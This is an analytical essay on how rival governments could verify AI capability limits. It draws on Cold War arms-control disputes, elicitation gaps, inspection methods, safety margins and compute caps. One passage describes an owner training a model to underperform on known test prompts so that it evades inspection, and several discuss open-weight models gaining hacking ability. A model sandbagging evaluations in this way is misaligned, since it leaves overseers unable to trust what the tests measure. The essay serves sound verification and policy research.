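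V4 Pro's results show how hard it is to tell the errors apart afterwards. The model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but only 44% on PortBench, which is private. The drop suggests contamination, but GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73% to 41%, so the drop isn't peculiar to Chinese models, and PortBench may be harder for weaker models. PortBench also requires long work with tools, so a scaffold poorly suited to V4 Pro would lower its score too.

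Other comparisons rule out a single explanation. V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI has made public, so secrecy can't account for that gap. It was 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of self-contained puzzles, so an agent scaffold is unlikely to have caused that one. The simplest reading is that V4 Pro really was weaker than Opus in several areas that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks did not cover, and that both errors contributed to the gaps by an unknown amount.

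The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on outputs from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. If this explanation is right, a better prompt won't help much, because the model never learned the skill, but further training might. The agencies' joint results are also consistent with a token budget that was too small, in which case more tokens would raise the score without any training.

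### What two more months of training did

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and other post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

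Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on the CyberGym benchmark. The comparison may be unfair to the American models because a Chinese company would normally have only the public versions, which restrict hacking. CAISI could test such models with their external safeguards off.

Other evidence also points to a large improvement. GLM-5.2 had never achieved arbitrary code execution in the agencies' ExploitBench tests. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.2's successor could build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for stronger safeguards, but they also cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

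CAISI's July assessment accurately described how GLM-5.2 performed under the stated conditions, but anyone who had treated it as a limit on what the underlying base model could become would have been wrong within about two months. The model's lag behind the frontier would have given little warning either. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is no closer to the frontier than AISI had placed GLM-5.2, because the American models had also improved.

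## Arms-control disputes over what a known weapon could do

Negotiators in the 1970s already knew that one side could improve a weapon after the other had assessed it. American satellites regularly photographed Soviet bombers and air-defence missiles, but US officials argued for years about what these weapons could do. They disagreed about a bomber's range and about whether missiles built to hit aircraft could also hit ballistic missiles.

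### How far the Backfire could fly

The Tupolev Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, became a problem in the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II). The United States and the Soviet Union planned to limit each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. If the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, the Soviet Union would have to give up another weapon for every Backfire it kept. The treaty documents reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979) list 156 Soviet heavy bombers, excluding the Backfire. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study by a US Air Force colonel (Croker, 1980), cites a draft Senate report's estimate that there would be nearly 400 Backfires by the time the treaty expired.

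The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* explains that the Soviet Union at first wanted to call a weapon strategic if it could hit the other country's homeland from wherever it was deployed. That would have covered American fighter-bombers in Europe. The US wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range, so its case against the Backfire depended on how far the aircraft could fly.

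A bomber's range depends on how it flies and what it carries. It goes farthest when it cruises high and below the speed of sound, and it loses much of that distance if it flies low to avoid radar or makes a supersonic dash. A heavier payload leaves less weight for fuel. Croker's table of published data gives the Backfire an empty weight of about 52 tonnes, 68 tonnes of fuel, a maximum payload of 10 tonnes and a maximum take-off weight of 122 tonnes. The first three add up to 130 tonnes, so a fully armed Backfire would have had to leave behind about 8 of the 68 tonnes of fuel. The crew could reach a more distant target if they did not plan to return to base, or if a tanker refuelled the aircraft in flight.

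US analysts measured the Backfire bomber in satellite photographs and worked out how much of its volume could hold fuel. They then had to make assumptions about the engines and the flight profile. The table gives the main results, most of them from The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*.

| Who gave the figure | Distance | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet General Kozlov, 1976 | 2,200–2,400 km | Radius, out and back |
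| CIA and State Department, 1976 | About 6,500–7,700 km | Total range without refuelling |
| US Air Force, 1976 | About 10,000 km | Total range without refuelling |
| Figure known after the Cold War | About 6,800 km | Total range |

The Soviet figure, a radius of 2,400 km, came up in Moscow in January 1976. Kissinger reported in *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant* that he had asked which flight profile it assumed and how far the bomber could go if it stayed high and subsonic. General Kozlov only repeated the official "maximum operational" radius. Kissinger later told President Ford that the figure was "not a lie based on design mission profile", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A 2,400 km radius means a round trip of 4,800 km, and the range that became known after the Cold War is about 40% longer. Some of the difference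 is normal, because a combat radius allows for fuel used in the attack and a reserve. The Soviet figure could therefore be accurate for the mission the bomber was designed for and still be a poor guide to its maximum range.

The American estimates differed because they rested on different assumptions. According to The Space Review, the earlier estimates of a longer range all assumed that most of the available volume held fuel, that the engines matched an improved version of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that take-off and cruise were aerodynamically ideal. The CIA dropped these assumptions after receiving new intelligence, which is still partly secret. A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 found the evidence inconclusive and wrote that the answer depended largely on the analyst's assumptions.

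Careful outsiders could estimate a weapon's capabilities well from very little evidence. In the late 1970s Bill Sweetman, a British aviation writer, traced the Backfire from a grainy magazine photograph and estimated that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel. He reasoned that the outer wings were too thin to hold much, and that tanks too far forward would unbalance the aircraft. In 1992 a Tupolev fact sheet gave the figure as 54 tonnes, which would make the 68 tonnes in Croker's table about a quarter too high.

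Institutional interests also affected the argument. Critics alleged in the press that the CIA had slanted its estimate to help the administration reach an agreement. On the other side, an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, whose team had worked on the CIA's estimate, told Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened the company's fighter contract unless the team changed its numbers. That account is second-hand, but it is a reminder that a government's experts may not be free to report what they find.

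In their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the agencies agreed that the Backfire would have considerably more intercontinental capability with refuelling, even if the lowest range estimate was right. The Soviet Union had few tankers, and satellites could show whether it was building more. American negotiators could therefore get some protection by limiting refuelling and the number of Backfires without first agreeing on the range.

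### What Brezhnev promised in Vienna

Kissinger had tried to avoid the range question in 1976. He first offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count all later ones. When the Soviets refused, he proposed a ceiling of 275 until 1982, which also failed. The Carter administration then asked for assurances outside the treaty's main limits, including a constant production rate, no bases in the Arctic and no tankers stationed with the bombers. Secretary of State Vance told the Senate that satellites and other American sensors could detect Backfires being paired with tankers. According to Croker, Vance was less sure that anyone could verify a ban on upgrading the aircraft's range or payload.

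On 16 June 1979, two days before he and Carter signed SALT II in Vienna, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the Backfire. It called the aircraft a medium bomber and said the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental capability. The Soviet Union said it would not increase the aircraft's radius of action enough to let it strike the US, and did not intend to give it that ability in any other way, "including by in-flight refueling". It also said that it would not increase the production rate.

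The statement did not specify the present rate. Carter asked whether it was 30 aircraft a year, and Foreign Minister Gromyko refused to answer. The argument lasted into the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure. The documents reproduced by FAS include his confirmation and Carter's reply that he considered the commitments essential to the treaty.

The United States could check the production rate fairly well by satellite. American photo-interpreters later counted 30.5 Backfires for the year to July 1983, against a limit of 30. Senator Levin, who supported the treaty, had earlier wondered whether 31 or 32 would be grounds for withdrawing from it. A panel of outside experts appointed in 1976 had predicted 500 Backfires by 1984, but there were 235.

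The promise about refuelling was harder to interpret. The Backfire had carried a refuelling probe, the pipe that connects it to a tanker, since the first production version. Some senators therefore thought the Soviet Union had promised not to give the aircraft something it already had. The statement does not mention the probe, but The Space Review reports that the Soviet Union agreed not to fit it. A good photograph would show whether an aircraft had one.

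Critics objected that a country could break such a promise in wartime. The House Armed Services Committee's panel called assurances that would hold in peace but not in war "wholly irrelevant". This objection is fair for the last days before an attack but less convincing for the years before, because a large refuelled bomber force would also need tankers and trained crews. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the US could probably detect large-scale preparations, though it did not rule out a secret plan to use Backfires as a reserve against the US.

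The Soviet promise not to extend the Backfire's radius was the least secure. Carter said that any significant upgrade in range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement, and the Soviets replied that American interpretations did not bind them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three quarters of a strategic weapon. The full Senate never voted on SALT II, though both governments said they would observe its terms.

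### Air-defence missiles under the ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a small number of interceptors at fixed sites, to prevent either from building a nationwide defence against the other's nuclear missiles. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles. If it could upgrade these to hit ballistic missiles, it might gain much of the banned defence without building new sites. In the 1960s, CIA and military analysts had disagreed over whether the SA-5, a long-range Soviet air-defence missile, could hit ballistic missiles.

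Article VI(a) of the treaty addressed the danger by restricting missiles, launchers and radars other than those the treaty allowed for missile defence. The parties agreed not to give them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and not to test them "in an ABM mode". Capabilities were the main concern, but outsiders could not see inside a Soviet missile or its computer. They could, however, watch many of its tests with radar, satellites and ships.

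The treaty did not define a test in an ABM mode, but the US delegation had given its own interpretation on 7 April 1972, shortly before the signing. The US would object if an air-defence missile flew against a target on a path like that of a strategic ballistic missile, flew higher than needed to hit an aircraft, or was tested together with ABM equipment at the same test range. It made an exception for radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges.

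That exception soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974 the US saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an SA-5 radar to track strategic missiles during test flights. The tracking could have been practice for missile defence or ordinary range work, and the radar would have looked much the same in either case. American officials raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that handled disputes under the treaty. The Soviet side denied any test in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to be used for range safety and instrumentation. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

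The Commission agreed a fuller definition in 1978, and in 1985 it added restrictions on operating air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time on a test range. In reports to Congress in 1985, the Reagan administration judged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the ban on testing, because its air-defence and ABM equipment had operated together so often. Although the United States had watched tests for ten years, the administration found insufficient evidence to determine whether Soviet air-defence missiles had actually gained the forbidden capability.

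### The speed and range limits of 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles such as Iraq's Scuds. The treaty allowed such defences in principle, since it limited only defences against strategic ballistic missiles, but it didn't specify the speed or range at which a missile became strategic. An interceptor that could hit a fast regional missile might also have some chance against a strategic one. The Clinton administration proposed judging these systems by what they had demonstrated in tests rather than by what they might be able to do.

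On 26 September 1997 the US, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements on where to draw the line. The first covered slower interceptors. A system would comply with Article VI(a) if, in its tests,

- the interceptor never flew faster than 3 km per second;
- the target missile never flew faster than 5 km per second; and
- the target's range was no more than 3,500 km.

The limits on the target's speed and range correspond, because a ballistic missile has to reach about 5 km per second to fly 3,500 km. An intercontinental missile travels at around 7 km per second, which gives a defender less time to react. The limit on the interceptor's speed mattered because a faster interceptor can protect a larger area.

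The second statement dealt with faster interceptors. It applied the same target limits to their tests, but meeting those limits did not automatically make a system compliant with the treaty, so each government still had to judge its own system. The statement also banned space-based interceptors.

These limits were partly arbitrary. The SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile treated as strategic in the first round of SALT, had a range of no more than about 3,000 km, so a target like it would have been within the limits. An interceptor that hit a target moving at 5 km per second might also hit one moving at 6. The limits didn't settle whether it could, but they were specific enough that both sides knew which tests would break the agreement.

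The 1997 statements never entered into force, so nobody knows how well their limits would have worked. Russia ratified them in 2000, but President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, and the US left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

### A Soviet fighter in Japanese hands

Examining a rival's weapon resolved much more uncertainty when the weapon was an aircraft. On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew a MiG-25 to Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum. Some Western analysts had feared that the MiG-25 was a long-range, highly manoeuvrable fighter. Japanese and American specialists took it apart and found a heavy aircraft built mostly of steel, with engines that burned a lot of fuel and a radar that used vacuum tubes. It was very fast in a straight line but poorly suited to dogfights.

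The specialists could set an upper limit on the MiG-25's performance because weight, engine thrust and fuel capacity limit any aircraft, however good the pilot. Belenko could also tell them how Soviet pilots flew it and what they avoided, which is help that a thief of model weights rarely gets. But the findings applied only to the version they had examined. The Soviet Union later gave the MiG-25 a better radar, which it had to build and install one aircraft at a time.

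### Why outward signs work less well for AI

In both treaty disputes, negotiators relied on something the other side could observe instead of a judgement about what the weapon could do. They used the production rate and refuelling equipment for the Backfire, and the speed and range of the target in a test for air-defence missiles. SALT II applied the same method to missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Once either side had tested a type of missile with such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them.

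A rule of that kind would suit AI models, because copies of a model have identical weights. If one copy completes a dangerous task in a fair test, every other copy can do it with the same scaffold and budget. Seeing no test is much less reassuring for a model than for a missile. Generals would hesitate to rely on an interceptor that had never hit a fast target, and foreign radars might detect the tests. A developer can try a new scaffold thousands of times inside a data centre without anyone outside knowing.

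The improvement itself is also hard to see. A refuelling probe is visible on an aircraft's nose, but the new scaffold that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was only a software change. Outsiders might notice better performance if the developer sold the improved system to the public, but probably not if it kept the system for its own government.

Copying also shortens the delay. The Soviet Union, building 30 Backfires a year, needed more than three years to add 100, and would have had to fit a new engine to each bomber separately. A developer can send new scaffold code, or a newly trained set of weights, to all its data centres within hours. The number of copies it can run at once still depends on its chips and electricity, which is one reason modern proposals for observable limits on AI often start with computing power. But a cap on chips would not work quite like the cap on Backfires,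 because a developer can get more out of the same chips with a better scaffold.

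## How to check that a model stays below an agreed line

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will keep a model that can complete 50% or more of a set of simulated attacks on company networks. In the earlier notation, C(w,T,B) must stay below 50%, where C(w,T,B) is the highest score that any procedure within budget B would get from the weights w on the tasks T. A government that holds the other's weights can prove a breach by finding one procedure within the budget that reaches 50%. To prove compliance, it would have to show that every procedure within the budget scores below 50%, but it can try only a few of them.

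A proven breach is strong evidence because other people can repeat it. The accuser hands over the prompt, scaffold and settings, and a neutral team runs them on the same weights. But the test needs enough tasks. If the limit is 50%, a score of 58 out of 100 is not enough, because the margin of error is about 10 points either way and the true rate could be under the limit. A score of 290 out of 500 is the same rate, but the margin is about four points, so the whole range is above the limit. The agreement also has to fix the testing budget, since almost any model could breach the limit after enough further training.

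### Proof from a stolen copy

An intelligence service that stole a rival's weights can't publicly show that the model crosses the agreed line without admitting the theft. The rival would learn that its security had failed and start looking for the spy or software flaw responsible. It could also deny that the file was its model, and other governments would struggle to find out who was right. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count national intelligence among six possible ways of verifying an agreement, but warn that third parties find its results harder to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention stealing and testing a model as a fallback when no secure method of inspection exists.

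The service could instead keep quiet about the theft and ask for an inspection on other grounds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such challenge inspections in a draft treaty. An executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve them by consensus, so the accused government could apparently block them.

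If the inspection went ahead, the service's staff could use a procedure they had perfected on the stolen copy. That might also reveal the theft, since it would look suspicious if a complicated attack scaffold worked on the first try against a model no outsider is supposed to have used. The service may therefore have to choose between exposing one breach and keeping its access to the rival's next model.

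### A clause about ability and a clause about a test

Negotiators could define the limit either as the model being unable to do X or as the model scoring below S under protocol P with budget B.

The clause "cannot do X" covers the capabilities that worry the governments, including any that a future scaffold might bring out. But nobody can confirm that a model satisfies it, and an owner could break it without doing anything. If a university in a third country published a better scaffold, a model that had complied might then be in breach. A government that expected this might refuse to sign.

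Inspectors can check compliance with the clause about a score by running the test, if the clause is worded exactly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording the exact saved version of the model or the date of access, who ran the test, and what access they had. The token budget also needs a counting rule, because 100 million tokens can become 3.44 million when repeated input counts for less.

Chance still matters near the limit. Suppose P has 300 tasks and inspectors clear any model that completes 135 or fewer. They will wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% about 5% of the time. They will also fail a legal model with a true rate of 46% about 60% of the time. More tasks would reduce both errors, but testing would cost more.

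A model can pass the test and still do the prohibited task with a better scaffold. An owner who knows the test procedure in advance can also train the model to do badly with the test's prompts, while its own engineers use different ones. Baker and colleagues accept that a rule such as "scores below Y on a benchmark" may miss the policy goal behind it. The 1997 statements on missile defence were a similar compromise, in which limits on tests replaced a dispute about what the systems could do.

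*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each measured capability as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions. Similarly, a treaty could use the test to decide compliance but let either side reopen the matter if it finds a better procedure. The new procedure would become part of P, and the model's owner would have time to restrict the model before anyone accused it of cheating. But a government that adds its best scaffold to P also gives it to its rival.

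### Testing the right file

Scher and Thiergart describe a technical check meant to catch an owner who submits a weak model and keeps a better one elsewhere. Software computes a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both governments have approved. The chip signs the hash with a secret key. Inspectors then compare the hash from the test with one from the machines on which the owner normally runs its model, without seeing the weights.

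The method was close to ready in principle in 2024, but Nvidia's version worked only for models that ran on a single chip, and nobody had tested its security thoroughly enough to rely on it against a state. Baker and colleagues report that AISI has used technology of this kind to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those parties wanted to cooperate, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the technology would work against a government trying to cheat.

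Inspectors also learn nothing from matching fingerprints about machines they don't know exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look in the economy or the armed forces for the effects of a much more capable model. They add that two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be hard to detect.

Whistleblowers and interviews could fill some of this gap. The owner's engineers know which scaffold they use internally and how well the model scores with it, so one honest engineer could tell inspectors roughly how large the elicitation gap is. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work against loyal staff who lie well.

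### Letting inspectors train the model

Inspectors need permission to fine-tune the model, or they will miss abilities that appear only after further training. The computing cost is modest for a government, judging by the $202,000 DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero. The main obstacle is the owner's fear of exposing its secrets.

Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this work in a data centre that both governments trust to keep information from leaking. A trusted execution environment might also work, but the two sides would have to agree on every program the inspectors could run and every result they could see. They also raise the possibility of an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides build together to train and test the model. Its results would be only as good as its skill at eliciting the model's capabilities, and the model's owner would have little reason to improve that skill.

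Inspectors would also have to choose the training tasks well. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example in which testers train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test group, the training may do nothing to correct it. Splitting the tasks at random doesn't solve the problem when there are so few.

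Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient elicitation among the things an inspection would ideally provide. They say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems.

### A red team in place of the rival

Redwood Research's essay also explains that elicitation can put an upper limit on risk when the testers can outdo a particular set of attackers, as in Barnett and Thiergart's exception. Its example is a red team, a group that plays the attackers' part, made up of 100 full-time contractors. They are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. When someone publishes a better scaffold, both groups can use it, so the red team keeps its advantage.

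This reasoning holds for a fixed model in fixed conditions. But over several years, outsiders may improve scaffolds and training methods a great deal, and no red team can match the combined work of every researcher in the field. Redwood Research suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods change. Repeated tests protect people only while the developer keeps the weights on its own secure servers, where it can respond to a worrying result.

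In a dispute between states, the red team would have to match the owner's engineers, who know the model better. An agreement could narrow that gap by requiring the owner to hand over its best internal scaffold along with the model. Inspectors could check whether it had done so by consulting whistleblowers or by comparing the scaffolded model's performance with that of the owner's commercial products.

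### How wide a margin

If inspectors expect to underestimate a model's capabilities, they can set the highest passing score below the agreed line. Suppose the line is 50% and the model scores 30%. The 20-point margin is enough only if better elicitation would raise the score by less than 20 points.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published gains from methods applied after a model's main training. The table applies three of these gains to the 30% score, one at a time. One column adds the number of points gained in the original experiment, and the other multiplies the model's odds of success by the same factor as in that experiment.

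| Method | Reported change | 30% plus the same points | 30% with the same change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions step by step | 52% to about 60% | 38% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's checked programs | 7.5% to 38.2% | 61% | 77% |
| A more elaborate scaffold for answering research questions | 32% to 71% | 69% | 69% |

Adding the gain from step-by-step checking leaves the model below the line, but adding either of the other two gains puts it well over. The fine-tuning result also depends heavily on how one applies the gain to a new test, and the original experiment doesn't show which method is right.

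Adding all three gains to 30% would give an impossible 108%. The gains can't simply be summed because they come from different benchmarks and different models, and some methods may produce some of the same improvement.

Inspectors would have to set the pass mark at 11% to allow for the largest of these gains, or at 42% to allow for the smallest. These results come from models from 2023 or earlier, often with weak starting points, so they may exaggerate what a careful inspection would miss. Allowing for the 13-point gap between Anthropic's own simple scaffold and the best public one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would put the pass mark at 37%. Each extra point of margin also bans some harmless models. If the model measured at 30% could score at most 35%, a pass mark of 11% would ban it for no benefit.

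AI companies have faced the same choice in their safety policies. Anthropic built a margin into the scoring of its 2023 policy, according to Davidson and colleagues. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the model reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. With ten tasks, a model that succeeded 10% of the time on five and never on the rest would reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%.

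According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies by 2026 under which certain levels of capability trigger stronger protections. Such a policy can still fail to examine how large the elicitation gap is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 50% on whether it justified that its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The policy committed the developer to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating the model, but gave no evidence that these would equal an attacker's efforts.

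### Measuring gains in training compute

Score gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with F operations, and a better scaffold raises its score. If a model without that scaffold would need F′ training operations to reach the same score, the gain is F′ / F.

They estimated how much training compute step-by-step checking was worth by comparing its gain with that of a larger model. About 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%, while checking raised it by eight points. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, eight points correspond to 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about eight times the compute.

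Most of the methods in the survey improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though data cleaning cost about 10%. Some methods also made the model much more expensive to run, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Epoch AI's summary of the survey, published under the same title, gives 5 to 30 times as the typical range. At the top of that range, a small team could improve an existing model on certain tasks as much as a developer could by training a new one with 30 times the compute.

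Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments, so they place little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to report benchmarks on which their methods do well. Many of the larger models used for comparison were also trained too little for their size, which understates the benefit of extra compute and makes the method look better than it is.

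The unit can also become meaningless when more training hardly improves a score, because even a small gain then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One estimate for a mathematics benchmark came to 1.2 million times the training compute, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. Scaffolds that let a model run programs or browse the web may have no compute equivalent, because no amount of training would let the model do those things without them.

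A gain of 20 also doesn't mean a model is 20 times better trained in general. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several methods gives much less than the product of their individual gains, but they found too few studies to check. An inspector can therefore treat the figures as a warning that cheap methods may matter a great deal, but can't use them to calculate a margin.

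### Certificates that expire

A certificate that a model has passed inspection becomes less reliable as elicitation improves, so an agreement could give it an expiry date. The pass mark would then depend on how long the certificate lasts:

pass mark = agreed line − sampling error − present elicitation gap − (monthly improvement × months until the next test)

Suppose the line is 50%, the sampling error is five points, the present gap is ten points, and better elicitation raises scores by one point a month. A 12-month certificate would then require a score of 23% or less, and a three-month certificate 32% or less. A model that scored 30% could hold a certificate for five months. Frequent testing therefore lets an owner keep models that yearly testing would rule out.

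These figures are invented, and the monthly improvement is the hardest to replace with a real figure. Eli and Joel, researchers working with the non-profit SaferAI, tried to extend the work of Davidson and colleagues to estimate a trend over time, partly to assess the risk from stolen and open models. They concluded that existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed. The improvement may also come in jumps, as when OpenAI changed two settings and nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

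An agreement could deal with jumps in capability by requiring a new test whenever an important tool appears. Inspectors would need a rule for what counts as important, such as a gain of at least five points on agreed tasks. They could try each new scaffold on an open-weight model first, which would spare the owner many inspections. The results would sometimes mislead them, because the scaffold that worked best for Gemini in Starace's experiment worked worst for Claude Haiku.

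The certificate should also lapse when the owner changes the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 after about two months of further training on the same base model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure audit trails that could show how much one version of a model differs from another. Inspectors might then accept small repairs without a full test, though a short training run can change a model's abilities considerably while barely changing its weights.

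Computing power would be a small part of the burden of retesting. At AISI's limit of about $80 per attempt at its simulated network attack, a hundred attempts would cost about $8,000. The host would have to admit inspectors several times a year, and companies would have to build businesses on models that might become illegal at the next test.

### Limits on computing power

Some proposals would avoid most of these tests by limiting the computing power that developers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) argues for a cap on training because total training compute is a key determinant of what a model can do. Governments have already used training compute to trigger duties lighter than a cap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive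 order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four specify thresholds: those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*), and Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*). The table gives training limits in total operations and computing cluster limits in operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

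| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | Post-training banned above 10<sup>23</sup>; clusters monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Clusters banned above 10<sup>19</sup> per second, licensed above 10<sup>17</sup>; licences for changes that raise capability |
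| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Clusters banned above 10<sup>20</sup> per second, licensed above 10<sup>18</sup> |

The limits in the bans on training differ by a factor of 1,000, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for that reason. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model each took four to five times 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and both would have exceeded the limit.

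Chips are easier to watch than a model's abilities because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. One company makes nearly all the advanced processors, and another makes all the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s has the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

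Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the owner declares every job, a verifier repeats a sample of the jobs, and both sides check that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This leaves some room for error because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An owner might therefore declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips had performed 1.5 times as many.

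### What compute limits miss

The main objection to compute limits is that they track capability only loosely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>24</sup> operations using only about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level at which their draft requires any monitoring.

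A treaty body can lower the thresholds over time. Scher and colleagues would let its director make urgent changes that lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another proposal, in which governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. But each reduction extends the limits to smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods, a restriction they acknowledge is controversial. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could limit capabilities indefinitely, and see verification more as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

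A limit on training new models also comes too late for weights that already exist. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this with a separate limit on post-training, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero would only just have exceeded it. If DeepSeek's chips ran at a third of an H100's peak rate, its 101,000 GPU hours came to about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A slightly more efficient developer could have stayed within the limit, but would still have needed approval and monitoring.

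Small clusters create another gap. At half their peak rate, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 15 days and 10<sup>23</sup> in about five months. They have too little memory to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way, but they could fine-tune smaller models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of 128 chips so that the groups can run models but can't join in a large training run. At half the H100's peak rate, one such group could still perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations of post-training in less than three weeks.

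These training limits don't cover better scaffolds at all. The draft's definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes anything that doesn't change the weights, such as prompting. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase capability, but a regulator would then have to measure the increase, which brings back the problem of testing.

Limits on inference compute would constrain scaffolds that need many attempts or long reasoning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count inference and post-training. A cap on a cluster's speed covers training and inference, since the same chips do both, but it limits the number of copies of a model that can run more than it limits what each copy can do. If each token takes two operations per weight, 100 H100s running a trillion-weight model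 at a tenth of their peak rate would need under six hours to process 100 million tokens, which is enough for a full attempt at AISI's network attack. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, and Baker and colleagues doubt that a model must run at large scale to be dangerous.

### Keeping the weights in one place

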